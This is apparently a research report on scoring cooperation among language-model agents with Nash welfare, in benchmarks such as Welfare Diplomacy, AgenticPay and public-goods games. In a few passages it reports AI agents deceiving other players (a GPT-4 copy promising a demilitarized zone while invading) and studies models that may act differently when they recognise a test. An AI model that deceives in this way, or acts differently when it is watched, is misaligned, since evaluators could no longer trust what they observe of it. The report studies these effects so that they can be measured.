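The split is exact only within a single game. Across several games, the average of the roots generally differs from the average gain multiplied by the average evenness, so researchers who want to report both parts have to calculate them for each game before averaging. Zeros also remain awkward. Like Mukobi and colleagues, UNDP handles them by smoothing. It adds one year to everyone's schooling before measuring inequality in education.

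### What the fairness theorem covers

Caragiannis and colleagues make the strongest fairness case for the product. They studied how to divide goods that can't be split, such as jewelry or furniture, when people's valuations are additive, meaning that each person values a bundle at the sum of the values of its items.

Ideally, nobody would prefer another person's bundle to their own, but this is impossible if two people both want a single ring. A weaker standard, envy-freeness up to one good, requires that if one person envies another, removing some single item from the other's bundle would end the envy. Caragiannis and colleagues proved that any division with the highest possible product meets this standard and is also Pareto-efficient. Maximizing the sum or the minimum doesn't guarantee envy-freeness up to one good.

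The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the product of utilities is at its maximum, but Ann would still envy Ben whichever single item was removed from his bundle. Among his items that Ann values, one has the smallest ratio of Ben's loss to Ann's gain. Giving her that item would raise her utility by a large enough percentage to outweigh the percentage drop in his, so the product would rise. That is impossible because the product is already at its maximum, so Ann can't envy Ben that strongly.

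Maximizing the product can favor a more equal division when the total and the minimum are both tied. A user of Spliddit, a website that helps people divide things fairly, complained after testing it with three people and five equally valuable items. The site gave three items to one person and one to each of the others. Its algorithm looked for the highest total among divisions that met a certain minimum standard, and every complete division of these items has the same total. A split of two, two and one also has the same minimum, one item, but its product is 4 instead of 3. Spliddit switched to maximizing the product in May 2016.

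The theorem applies only to the division with the highest possible product. Its guarantee doesn't cover outcomes that merely have high Nash welfare, and most of the outcomes a benchmark scores fall short of the maximum. If two people divide ten identical coins seven to three, root Nash welfare is 4.58 out of a possible 5, or 92% of the maximum. Yet the person with three coins would still envy the other if the other had one fewer coin, or even three fewer.

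Supply centers also aren't additive goods. A center's value depends on how many units its owner needs to defend it, which depends on the owner's other centers and on what the neighbors are doing. Caragiannis and colleagues show that for some broader classes of valuations, sometimes no division is both efficient and envy-free up to one good.

Restrictions on who can have what also weaken the guarantee. In *Constrained Fair and Efficient Allocations*, Cookson, Ebadian and Shah studied limits on the bundles people may receive, such as a maximum number of items from each category. For a broad class of these limits, they proved only that each person values their own bundle at least half as much as anyone else's after one item is removed from the other person's bundle. In Diplomacy, geography and armies restrict the possible divisions in ways this result doesn't cover.

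When no division can give everyone positive utility, a plain Nash welfare score is 0 for every division. Caragiannis and colleagues instead first maximize the number of people with positive utility, then the product of those people's utilities.

### How often the choice changes the result

Many comparisons come out the same with all three measures. *From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) introduced AgenticPay, a benchmark that provides a direct test of this. Language models negotiate purchases, taxi rides, food deliveries and apartment rentals in 160 tasks, some with one buyer and one seller and others with several of each. Each model played both the buyers and the sellers, so the main results come from self-play.

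The parties bargain over price and other terms, such as delivery time or lease length. When the price rises, the buyer loses exactly what the seller gains, so the sum doesn't change. The sum measures how well the models find terms that create value, while the product and the minimum also depend on how they split that value. Liu and colleagues divide each side's gain by the largest joint gain available and score failed deals as 0. The highest possible scores are 0.25 for the product, 1 for the sum and 0.5 for the minimum.

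| Model | Product | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.075 | 0.54 | 0.148 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.064 | 0.43 | 0.126 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.060 | 0.41 | 0.119 |
| InternVL3-38B | 0.044 | 0.29 | 0.085 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | 0.043 | 0.35 | 0.083 |

Only the bottom two models, Qwen and InternVL, change places. Liu and colleagues describe them as nearly tied, which is true of the product and the minimum, but Qwen's sum is about a fifth higher. Qwen created more value but divided it less evenly, which the product alone would not show.

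These averages also show why each deal's result has to be split into average and evenness before averaging across deals. The square root of Claude's average product is 0.253, which is higher than its average gain per side of 0.215. That can't happen in a single deal, because a geometric mean is never higher than the ordinary average.

Other scoring decisions mattered at least as much as the choice between sum, product and minimum. AgenticPay's headline score starts from the product, then adds a bonus for reaching a deal and a discount for delay. By that score GPT-5.4 is ahead of Claude, which ran out of time more often. When Liu and colleagues rescored the same contracts assuming that better terms bring diminishing returns, Claude's product rose to 0.071 and Gemini's fell to 0.068, so Claude replaced Gemini as the leader. Under the original utilities, Gemini led on all three welfare measures.

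GT-HarmBench shows similar agreement: the same outcome is best under three welfare functions in 90% of its scenarios. The results are less reassuring in a negotiation benchmark with more players. Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, reproduced a test in which six parties negotiate over a construction project. Each party has a private scoring table and a minimum score it will accept. A deal passes if at least five parties accept it, including two with veto power. The results list one model per row, which suggests that the same model played all six parties, although the paper doesn't state this outright.

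Carrasco Pollo and colleagues added three metrics, the sum, minimum and product of the parties' utilities, to check whether models were raising the total at one party's expense. They report that the minimum and the product largely followed the sum, and conclude that no single party was dominating. But their charts cover only two models, and their acceptance figures suggest a problem the charts could miss. Qwen2.5-72B reached a passing deal in 85% of its 20 games, but none of those deals satisfied all six parties. A version of Llama 70B trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 reached a passing deal in 90% of its games and satisfied all six in 65%.

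The product in these charts uses raw utilities, so it stays positive even when a party gets less than its threshold. If the threshold were the disagreement point, every one of Qwen's passing deals would give at least one party a negative gain.

The difference between the two benchmarks probably comes from which parties can refuse a deal. In AgenticPay's two-party deals, either side can walk away, and a contract counts only if neither side loses by it. This limits how badly off either side can be when the total is high. In the construction game, four of the six parties have no veto, so the others can agree to a deal that is bad for one of them. In Welfare Diplomacy, no power can veto an invasion, and the total can be high even when several powers get nothing. Agreement between the measures in two-party trade is therefore weak evidence that they would agree in Welfare Diplomacy.

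## How did language models score against the random and hard-coded baselines?

A root Nash welfare of 2 is hard to interpret without knowing what very good play and aimless play would score. Mukobi and colleagues therefore tested six language models alongside three comparison policies. Optimal Prosocial follows a fixed peaceful script, Random acts at random, and Exploiter turns to conquest partway through the game. Each policy, like each model, played all seven powers.

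### The 2023 experiment

The models were OpenAI's GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4-base (a version of GPT-4 without the usual assistant training); Anthropic's Claude 2.0 and the smaller Claude Instant 1.2; and the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Meta's Llama 2. Newer models have long since replaced all six.

None of the models had any training for the game. A program described the game to them in text and converted their replies into moves. Each copy of a model received the rules, summaries of earlier conversations, the current turn's messages, everyone's orders from the last three turns, the board state and the legal moves. It replied with private reasoning, a list of orders and messages to the other powers. Games lasted ten in-game years, with three rounds of messages per turn, and each model played five games.

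The published 95% intervals come from bootstrapping, which repeatedly draws five scores at random from the five observed ones, allowing repeats, and averages each set of five. The interval covers the middle 95% of those averages. With so few games, this method tends to understate the uncertainty. If the scores follow a bell curve, the interval is typically more than a third narrower than the standard interval for five measurements. It can still be very wide when some games score 0. For example, a model that scored 3 in one game and 0 in the other four would average 0.6, with an interval from 0 to 1.8.

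### The highest possible score

Under the Optimal Prosocial policy, each power spends the first year moving peacefully into its assigned neutral centers, then disbands all its units that Winter. Russia and Italy each add one center and the other five powers add two, which leaves Italy with four centers and everyone else with five. Nobody has a unit left, so each power's yearly points stay the same from then on. Root Nash welfare is the seventh root of 62,500, or 4.8431, as in the earlier example of an even split.

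Mukobi and colleagues use this as the upper bound on Nash welfare, and a short calculation confirms it for a ten-year game. The seven powers can earn at most 34 points each Winter, or 340 in total. To earn all 340, they must own every center and have no units on the board in every Winter, including the first. Without units, nobody can move after the first year, so the division of centers is permanent. They therefore do best by dividing the centers as evenly as possible from the start, as the script does.

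The powers could not beat the script by giving Italy another center later to make up for its smaller share. Italy would need a unit to take over that center, and any unit on the board in Winter subtracts a point, so the total would be at most 339. Even if split perfectly evenly, 339 points would give each power only 339/70 = 4.8429 a year, just below the script's 4.8431.

The margin is so small that the result depends on the length of the game. In a 19-year game, Italy could build an army in the ninth Winter, take Trieste the next year with Austria's consent, and then disband. Italy and Austria would each finish with 85 points, instead of 76 for Italy and 95 for Austria. The product of their scores would rise from 7,220 to 7,225, so the script would no longer be optimal.

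The bound also applies only if researchers score each game separately. If they first average each power's points over many games, the powers can score higher by taking turns holding only four centers. Each would then average 34/7 points a year, for a root of 4.857.

Some imaginary ten-year games help show what the scores in between mean. In each game, all the powers follow the same plan and nobody attacks.

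| What the powers do | Root Nash welfare |
|---|---|
| Keep one unit for every center | 0 |
| Divide the map as in the script, then neither build nor disband | 1.64 |
| The same, but disband everything in the last Winter | 1.97 |
| Take no neutral centers, and disband everything in the first Winter | 3.13 |
| Divide the map as in the script, and disband one unit each Winter | 4.50 |
| Follow the Optimal Prosocial script | 4.84 |

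Powers that disarm cautiously, disbanding one unit at a time, still get 93% of the maximum score, while powers that never disband units get about a third of it.

### How random play earns points

The Random policy chooses one of its possible actions at random each turn. It has no goals and can't follow through on agreements, but it can still earn Welfare Points under the rules. A unit captures an empty neutral center if it moves there and is still there at the end of Fall. The owner doesn't have to build a unit for the new center, and its random choices in Winter can include disbanding units. Most random attacks on occupied provinces fail because random orders rarely provide the support they need.

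In a board shown in *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (Mohammed, Naszadi and Niculae, 2026), for example, Turkey had four centers and three units at the end of the first year. In Winter it could order one of four builds (an army or a fleet, in Ankara or Constantinople) or disband one of its three units. Building would earn it 0 points that year, doing nothing 1, and disbanding a unit 2. Choosing one of the seven orders at random would therefore earn 0.86 points on average.

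Every power on that board had more centers than units. If they had all done nothing that Winter, Austria, France and Germany would have earned 2 points each and the other four would have earned 1 each. Root Nash welfare for the year would have been 1.35, without anyone disbanding a unit.

This makes Random's score a better reference point than 0 for judging an agent. An agent could score above 0 entirely by capturing neutral centers and failing to build, but scoring clearly above Random requires more than aimless play.

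However, Random doesn't estimate what competent players would earn without cooperating. Seven well-organized but distrustful powers might keep a unit for every center and score 0, which is lower than Random's score. Agents could therefore play well and still score below Random, or score slightly above it without having reached an agreement. A fourth baseline that takes neutral centers and then does nothing in Winter would be useful.

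### The results

Mukobi and colleagues show the scores in a bar chart and describe the main results in words, but they do not give the value of each bar. The calculated maximum is therefore the only exact figure in the table.

| Who plays all seven powers | Root Nash welfare |
|---|---|
| Optimal Prosocial | 4.84 |
| GPT-4 | Highest of the six models, above Random |
| Claude 2.0 | Above Random |
| GPT-3.5, GPT-4-base, Llama 2 | Apparently at or below Random |
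| Claude Instant 1.2 | Lowest of the six models |
| Exploiter | Below GPT-4 |

GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 apparently beat the Random baseline. The chart's caption lists them as doing so, but the text reports only that many agents scored at or below Random.

These results only partly support the paper's summary. In the abstract, Mukobi and colleagues write that agents built on state-of-the-art models "attain high social welfare", which is a fair description of GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 if "high" means better than random play. But in the introduction they claim high welfare for most of the agents, which is hard to reconcile with many of them doing no better than Random. The best models also fell short of the maximum, and the paper leaves narrowing that gap to future work.

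Larger models tended to score higher than smaller ones, with GPT-4 ahead of GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.0 ahead of Claude Instant. Mukobi and colleagues suggest that cooperative capabilities may improve with scale, but they didn't test this, and these results can't establish it because they cover only two pairs of models, which differ in more than size.

### How the models reached their scores

Charts of units, centers and points over time show that GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 steadily reduced their forces, while Llama 2 seemed to alternate between disbanding many units and rebuilding them. Llama 2 also captured no neutral centers on average. This limited its score, because seven powers that never expand can score at most 3.13, even if they all disband in the first Winter.

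Mukobi and colleagues also read the messages and reasoning from GPT-4's five games. Its copies opened by proposing non-aggression pacts, took neutral centers and soon began to disband their units. Some kept units for a while, reasoning that they were vulnerable, but all eventually started disarming, and none rearmed. In one game, most of the units were gone by the fourth Winter.

The GPT-4 players hardly bargained. In one exchange, Austria said it would move toward Serbia and Bulgaria. Turkey replied that it had also planned to take Bulgaria, and Austria gave way at once. GPT-4 therefore earned the highest score among the models mostly by being peaceful and accommodating, and it made little use of the negotiating skills that the game's designers hoped to test.

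The Exploiter policy provides a useful check on whether root Nash welfare measures cooperation. It uses GPT-4 at the start and end of the game but switches in between to a policy trained to win ordinary Diplomacy, which replaces GPT-4's peaceful middle game with war. Root Nash welfare was lower when all seven powers used the Exploiter than when GPT-4 played throughout, as expected of a measure of cooperation.

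The Exploiters quickly captured all 34 centers, so they could have lost Nash welfare only by keeping units or by dividing the points unevenly, both of which war causes. Every language model, by contrast, held fewer centers than the Optimal Prosocial script.

### Messages and prompts

In a separate experiment, Mukobi and colleagues varied the number of message rounds per turn. Nash welfare was much lower without messages and tended to rise with more rounds. The agents' basic proficiency, a combined measure of well-formed replies, legal orders and centers claimed, stayed about the same, so the agents without messages probably didn't score lower just because they couldn't operate the game.

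The exchange over Bulgaria suggests that messages can keep powers from blocking each other's moves. If Austria and Turkey had each ordered one unit into the province without talking, neither would have got in. Messages also let a power announce that it is disarming, which may make its neighbors more willing to disarm too.

More recent evidence suggests that the content of messages matters, not just the opportunity to send them. Mohammed and colleagues had Google's Gemma-4-31B play all seven powers in four-year games, with five rounds of messages per phase and five games per condition. Depending on the condition, the players wrote in English, German, French or Arabic, sent no messages, or exchanged random ones, such as a greeting followed by a random number. Nash welfare was higher with meaningful messages than with random messages or silence.

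Mohammed and colleagues write that they used the same random policy setup as the 2023 experiment, in which the Random policy also chose its moves at random. If their random-message condition did this too, its lower score could partly reflect bad moves. The comparison with silence doesn't have this problem.

They also divided the powers into two language groups and passed messages between them through translation models of varying quality. Average points and Nash welfare stayed fairly stable, while the numbers of failed orders and collisions between units varied more. In 46 cases, a model translated "disarmament" as its opposite. Games with more of these errors tended to have more collisions, but the correlation between the errors and Nash welfare was only −0.03. A final welfare score therefore may not reflect serious misunderstandings during a game, at least if they are rare or the players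 recover from them.

In 2023, Mukobi and colleagues changed or removed 11 elements of the prompt to test their effect, using Claude Instant 1.2 because it was cheaper to run. Some changes raised the model's Nash welfare, perhaps because a shorter prompt was less confusing, but none raised it to the level of the random baseline. Others made the model play less proficiently or caused more conflicts. When the researchers tried some of the same changes on Claude 2.0 and GPT-4, welfare stayed the same or fell.

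The prompt was designed with GPT-4, so it may have suited the stronger models better. Part of the gap between GPT-4 and Claude Instant could therefore come from the prompt, but the experiment doesn't show how much. The wording of the prompt probably wasn't Claude Instant's only problem, since no change raised Claude Instant's score to Random's level.

### Whether newer models have done better

No published study appears to have repeated the 2023 comparison with newer models under the same conditions. The Gemma experiment is a later self-play run, but its games were shorter, so its scores aren't directly comparable. The maximum is still 4.84 points per year in a four-year game, but gradual disarmament takes up a larger share of the game. Powers that divide the map as in the script and disband one unit each Winter score 4.50 over ten years but only 3.98 over four, so a newer model could behave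 exactly like an older one and still score lower in the shorter game.

*DSGBench* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V2.5, on a set of strategy games that includes Diplomacy. Its Diplomacy prompts came from Mukobi and colleagues. But the models played against built-in programs or GPT-4o-mini, and the benchmark scored several aspects of play instead of Nash welfare, so the results can't show how well these newer models cooperate with copies of themselves.

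### A score measured from random play

The two outer reference marks can be combined into a single scale:

Rescaled score = (agent − Random) / (Optimal Prosocial − Random)

All three scores are root Nash welfare in self-play. An agent scores 0 if it does as well as Random, 1 if it reaches the maximum, and below 0 if it does worse than Random.

Tang and colleagues rescale their measures differently, using the lowest and highest theoretically possible values. In Welfare Diplomacy the lowest value is 0, so their method would divide root Nash welfare by 4.84. Random play would still receive a positive score, which readers could mistake for partial success.

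Measuring scores relative to Random requires a good estimate of Random's score. The table shows how the rescaled score would change if Random scored 1.0 or 1.5, both invented values for illustration.

| Agent's root Nash welfare | Rescaled, if Random scores 1.0 | Rescaled, if Random scores 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.26 | −0.45 |
| 1.3 | 0.08 | −0.06 |
| 2.5 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| 4.5 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
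| 4.84 | 1 | 1 |

An error in Random's score hardly affects the comparison for agents near the maximum, but it can change whether a weak agent appears better or worse than chance. Five games are too few for comparing weak agents with Random, especially if some of the games score 0. The Random policy doesn't need a language model, so researchers can run thousands of games with little compute.

The rescaled score is most useful for comparing agents that played under the same conditions. It keeps their ranking and shows where each falls between random play and the best possible result. The score is the same whether researchers count points per year or ten-year totals.

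Rescaling doesn't make games of different lengths equivalent. If Random scored 1.5 in both four-year and ten-year games, powers that disbanded one unit each Winter would get a rescaled score of 0.74 in the four-year game and 0.90 in the ten-year game. The same rescaled score in two different games also doesn't imply the same cooperative skill, because getting halfway to the maximum may be much harder in one game than in the other.

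Subtracting Random's score from the group's score also differs from using Random's points as each player's disagreement point. Suppose six powers earn 5 points a year and the seventh earns 1, while every power would earn 1.5 under Random. The group's root Nash welfare is 3.97, so its rescaled score is 0.74. With 1.5 as the disagreement point, the seventh power's gain would be −0.5, and the product of the seven gains would be negative. Rescaling after taking the root avoids this problem, but a group can then score well above Random even if one member earns less than it would under Random.

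## What besides cooperative skill can raise or lower a self-play score?

GPT-4 scored above the Random policy in Welfare Diplomacy, and Claude Instant 1.2 scored below it. Greater cooperative skill would explain the gap, but so would better handling of the game's interface, a stronger inclination toward peace, or habits that happen to work well together when every player shares them. The wording of the prompt can also change the score. These explanations lead to different predictions, so researchers can test them separately.

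### Basic competence

An agent can't carry out a peace plan if the program running the game can't read its orders. A unit without a valid order stays where it is, so a garbled move can leave a neutral center unclaimed, and a power that garbles a disbandment order loses a point. Mistakes can also raise the score. If a power with five centers and four units garbles the order to build a fifth unit, it earns one point that Winter instead of none.

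Mukobi and colleagues checked for such problems with their basic proficiency score, which averages the share of replies in the required format, the share of orders that are legal, and the share of the map's 34 supply centers that some power owns. Most of the models scored high, and GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 were not far ahead of GPT-3.5 and Claude Instant. Basic proficiency therefore can't explain all the variation in Nash welfare. It may explain some, because they cite the weaker models' lack of proficiency as a reason for not studying the effect of scale.

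The proficiency score is better at detecting garbled output than bad strategy, so a high score doesn't require good play. Seven powers that format every reply correctly, give only legal orders and never leave home still own 22 of the 34 centers, which gives them a score of 0.88.

Unclaimed centers also count as a lack of competence under basic proficiency, but agents may leave them alone to seem peaceful. On one board that Mukobi and colleagues published, from the fall of a game's third year, six centers were still neutral. France had an army next to Spain and a fleet next to Portugal, and no other power could reach either center that turn. Taking both would have earned France 16 more Welfare Points by the end of the ten-year game, provided it kept them and built no new units. Instead, France announced that its army would hold and its fleet would sail into the North Atlantic, and assured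 the others that it meant no aggression. The other powers were sending similar messages, and no unit had moved in the previous two movement turns.

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* contains clearer cases of incompetence. In its game, six players start with 40 units each and put 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, the players keep whatever they have left. If it falls short, they risk losing it all in a catastrophe, whose probability they know in advance.

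Copies of Qwen3-235B typically contributed 2 units a round for nine rounds, then almost all contributed nothing in the last. They reached the target in only 2% of games, though they would have reached it every time by repeating their previous move. Copies of Grok 4.20 always reached the target, but they reached it early and kept contributing. Their expected payoff was 5.0 units each, compared with a best possible average of 25.5 across the risk levels. The prompt didn't show the running total, so arithmetic errors may explain some of this waste.

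Researchers can distinguish interface trouble from a lack of cooperative skill by making the interface easier without changing the strategic problem. For example, they could display the total in the pool game or let Diplomacy agents pick from a numbered menu of legal orders. If welfare rises sharply, the original score partly measured how well agents could keep track of the total or write legal orders.

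### A peaceful disposition

A high score can also reflect an agent's disposition, meaning what it tends to do rather than what it can do. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, Cecilia Elena Tilli gives the example of an agent that is able to deceive but not inclined to.

GPT-4's transcripts suggest a strong disposition toward peace. In the private reasoning from the five self-play games described earlier, its copies never considered attacking another power. They also never proposed an alliance against anyone, and they very rarely tried to enter occupied territory. One copy playing France disbanded a fleet partly to signal its commitment to peace. In one game, after most units were gone, England praised the trust among the powers and decided to build nothing. No copy considered rearming to exploit its neighbors' weakness, and none made detailed plans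 in case a neighbor did.

GPT-4 could think about attacks. In ordinary Diplomacy, its copies sent one another explicit plans to attack a third power and described their invasions as defensive. One copy, playing Austria, assured Russia that it was leaving a province as a demilitarized zone while ordering its army in that province into Russian territory.

This contrast is some evidence of skill, because GPT-4 behaved differently under rules that reward peace. But the prompt changed along with the rules. The Welfare Diplomacy prompt described Welfare Points as an investment in citizens' welfare and suggested that a power with strong peaceful alliances might do well to disband units. It also warned that a power without an army won't always do well, but GPT-4's copies seem to have followed this warning less than the suggestion to disband.

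The lack of thoughts about attacking matters because a player can gain by attacking. In the earlier example, Germany finished with 77 points when it seized France's undefended centers and 50 when both countries disarmed. A skilled, self-interested player would consider the attack and might reject it for fear of retaliation. An agent that never thinks of attacking gets the same high welfare in self-play, because its copies don't think of it either. The difference became visible only when Mukobi and colleagues introduced an attacker.

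Researchers can test for disposition by changing the prompt's wording while keeping the incentives the same. In one of their 11 prompt changes, Mukobi and colleagues renamed Welfare Points "Oppression Points" and described them as an investment in controlling citizens. An agent that disarms because the rules reward it should still disarm after this change. However, the researchers ran the full set of changes only on Claude Instant. Testing GPT-4 would have been more informative, because its score was high and disposition might have been part of the reason.

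*Cooperation Without Adaptation* ran the opposite test, keeping the wording fixed and changing the incentives by varying the probability of catastrophe from 0 to 1. The group does best if nobody contributes when the probability is below one half, and if contributions exactly reach the target when it is above one half, for instance with 20 units from each player. Yet four of the five models contributed roughly 20 units at every positive level of risk. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did so almost always, so each copy finished with 20. That is the best possible result when the risk is 90%, so a test at that level alone would have made a fixed habit look like excellent cooperation. When the risk is 10%, the same result is only 56% of the best possible.

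Payments at zero risk are even more revealing, because there is no loss to prevent and so nobody benefits. The table shows how much each copy paid on average, out of 40 units, under three versions of the prompt. The base version said that the group "must" reach the target. The neutral version removed that kind of language, and the third version added that only the player's own final payoff mattered.

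| Model | Base prompt | Neutral wording | Neutral wording and stated goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 |

A disposition to contribute lowers the group's welfare here. Stating the goal removed most of the pointless payments for three models, but it didn't make most of them adjust their payments to the size of the risk. With the goal stated, Claude Haiku and Gemini still paid about 20 units when the risk was 10%. Strong risk aversion could explain those payments, but not the ones at zero risk.

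Lack of knowledge wasn't always the obstacle. When asked separately, Claude Haiku, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly identified which strategy paid more at low and high risk, but their payments hardly changed between the two. Welfare Diplomacy's prompt tells agents to maximize their own points, which reduces the worry about an unstated goal, but these results suggest it doesn't remove that worry entirely.

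Disposition also varies much more between models than some measures of strategic skill do. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), 25 models played 38 games. Their coordination scores ranged only from 0.62 to 0.85, but their cooperation rates in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer was a better predictor of its cooperation rate than its size, reasoning ability or generation.

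The rates also changed sharply between versions. The rate for OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3% with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% with GPT-5 Nano, while the rate for Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. A company that upgraded its agents could therefore see their self-play score rise or fall a lot without a comparable change in skill. The narrow spread in coordination scores is weaker evidence, because those games may also have been too easy to reveal differences between the models.

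Nash welfare can favor the less strategic of two cooperators. In Affonso's repeated games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through the ninth of ten rounds, then always defected in the tenth, when nobody could punish it. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round. In an idealized version of this contrast, each player earns 3 points per round for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. Two copies of an agent that always cooperates earn 30 points each, while two copies of an agent that defects only in the last round earn 28 each, because they respond to the change in incentives.

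### Habits that copies share

Two copies of a model can match each other's choices because they share a habit, without reasoning about each other. If each copy independently picks the first of two options 90% of the time, they match 82% of the time and differ 18% of the time. If they chose uniformly at random, both figures would be 50%. The habit therefore raises the score in a game that rewards matching and lowers it in one that rewards taking different roles.

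Sinishaw and colleagues found this pattern in their one-shot games, in which 13 models were told they were playing copies of themselves but couldn't communicate. They rotated the labels on the options so that a preference for the first one wouldn't look like coordination. On their scale, 1 is the best joint outcome, −1 is the worst, and 0 is the symmetric Nash equilibrium with the lowest total payoff, which serves as a baseline for players who can't coordinate.

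In two-player games, the two frontier models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, beat the equilibrium in nearly every type of game. Gemini reached the best joint outcome in five of the seven types. The 11 open-weight models made smaller and less consistent gains. Several did well in games where players had to make the same choice and badly in games where they had to make different choices. Gemma 3 12B, for example, scored below −0.5 in the second kind.

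Sinishaw and colleagues attribute these failures to the lack of any signal that could break the tie between identical reasoners. GPT-5.6 Luna nonetheless scored at least 0.86 in the same type of game. In the simplest form of that game, with equal payoffs for every successful split, copies that choose with the same probabilities can't average above 0. GPT-5.6 Luna's copies must therefore have acted on some difference between their positions, perhaps whose payoffs came first in the table, which looks more like skill than habit.

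Models scored lower in larger groups. In team games with four to six players and two options each, eight of the open-weight models scored below the equilibrium in three of the six types of game. With three options, nearly every model scored below it in nearly every type. Sinishaw and colleagues suggest that each added option makes it harder to predict how several teammates will divide themselves. They didn't run the frontier models in these games, so stronger agents may not do as badly. Welfare Diplomacy has even more players, but they can talk, and each plays a named country in a different place, which makes it easier to take different roles.

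Aharon and colleagues provide a way to measure how much matching comes from habit. They gave language models multiple-choice questions that other researchers had earlier given to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. In one version, a player earns the points for the option they pick, regardless of what anyone else does. In another, two players earn points only if they choose the same option. The index below would be 1 if everyone chose at random and rises as choices become more alike.

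| Who answered | Told only to pick | Told to match a partner |
|---|---|---|
| People in Amsterdam | 1.12 | 1.85 |
| Llama models, Amsterdam questions | 2.02 | 2.24 |
| Qwen models, Amsterdam questions | 1.77 | 1.92 |
| People in Nottingham | 1.20 | 2.18 |
| Llama models, Nottingham questions | 2.21 | 2.50 |
| Qwen models, Nottingham questions | 1.99 | 2.14 |

People's choices became much more alike when they had a reason to match, but the instruction to match added little for the models, whose choices were already alike without it. Each row for the models combines two or three closely related models, so exact copies would probably agree even more.

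On one question, the models did slightly worse when they tried to match. The options were to win champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing. When people needed to match, they overwhelmingly chose money, and their index rose from 1.46 to 4.33. The models most often chose chocolate, and their index fell from 2.80 to 2.71. Giving a model more time to reason didn't reliably help on these questions, and sometimes the model made an elaborate argument and ended up picking the first option on the list.

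The same comparison would work in Welfare Diplomacy. Before the copies exchange any messages, researchers could ask each one separately which neutral centers it expects to take. If the seven answers are already compatible, negotiation contributed little to a good division of the map. The score reflects more cooperative skill if the answers conflict and the copies resolve the conflicts by talking.

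Whether agents know that they are playing copies of themselves can also change the result. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had four copies of a model play a 20-round game in which each could contribute up to 10 points a round to a common pool. In some games, the players were told that the others were the same model, and in the rest, only that they were AI agents. Copies of Claude Sonnet 4 instructed to prioritize collective welfare contributed up to about 2.5 points more per round when told they were playing the same model. Copies of Llama 4 Maverick instructed to be selfish stopped contributing earlier when told this. In related two-player games, models instructed to prioritize collective welfare often contributed less when they were falsely told that they were facing themselves.

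An agent that knows it is playing a copy of itself may expect the copy to reason exactly as it does. It may then conclude that both will cooperate or both will defect, and so choose to cooperate. The writer Douglas Hofstadter called this superrationality. This reasoning works only with a partner that thinks the same way, so it could raise a self-play score without making the agent better at cooperating in general. Welfare Diplomacy's prompt referred only to "other players". Running the game with and without telling agents that they are playing copies would show how much this information affects the score.

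### Framing, familiar games and awareness of being tested

Multiplying every payoff by ten doesn't change how Nash welfare ranks outcomes, but it may change how language models play. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that, in 12,000 pairings of agents with prompts in five languages, changing the size of the payoffs changed how often models cooperated, even though the strategic problem was the same. The effect depended on the model and the language, so a ranking of models at one scale might not hold at another. Removing the story from a game can matter too. Models nearly always defected when GT-HarmBench reduced its prisoner's dilemmas to bare payoffs.

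Tilli argues that this sensitivity limits what simulated dilemmas can establish. Famous games such as the prisoner's dilemma almost certainly appear in models' training data, so a model may repeat what it has read about them instead of working out what to do. This was less of a problem for Welfare Diplomacy in 2023, when the variant was new. It is a bigger concern for later models, because Mukobi and colleagues describe the optimal script in their paper, where they also warn about leaked test data. An unfamiliar map with a different number of neutral centers would make a memorized script less useful.

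Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. Tilli considers this especially likely in scenarios unlike those where people use AI agents. Welfare Diplomacy's prompt explicitly describes the model as an expert AI playing a game. That could make the model more peaceful if it expects someone to judge its conduct, or more willing to attack if it thinks nothing real is at stake. Readers can't tell these effects apart from each other or from skill using the scores alone.

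Tilli's most serious objection is that strategic incompetence can look like cooperation. An agent that isn't good at pursuing its goal may fail to notice a profitable betrayal. Observers may then take its behavior as evidence that it is safe, when a more capable version would notice the opportunity and take it. The 2023 transcripts fit this description well, since GPT-4's copies had a stated goal and never considered the attacks that might have served it.

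The objection applies less to some newer models, such as Gemini 3 Pro, whose switch to defection in the final round is hard to attribute to strategic incompetence. But models that companies were deploying in 2026 still made pointless payments in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, so the problem had not disappeared. Tilli's preferred remedy is to study the separate properties that make agents cooperate or fail to.

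### What a low score can reveal

These objections mostly concern high scores. A low score is easier to interpret if the agent is competent at the game, because its partners are copies of itself and the result can't be blamed on a worse agent. Qwen's copies missed their target because of a habit they all shared, and anyone who deployed six of them together would have had the same problem. A low score shows that copies of the agent do badly together under those conditions, though the cause could be poor reasoning, an aggressive disposition or an unlucky habit.

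In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, even this defense is weak. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium, so a skilled selfish player scores as low against its copy as an unskilled one. Welfare Diplomacy is designed to avoid this by making cooperation worthwhile for selfish players too. If its designers are right that the full game, like the toy version, has peaceful equilibria, selfishness alone doesn't explain a low score.

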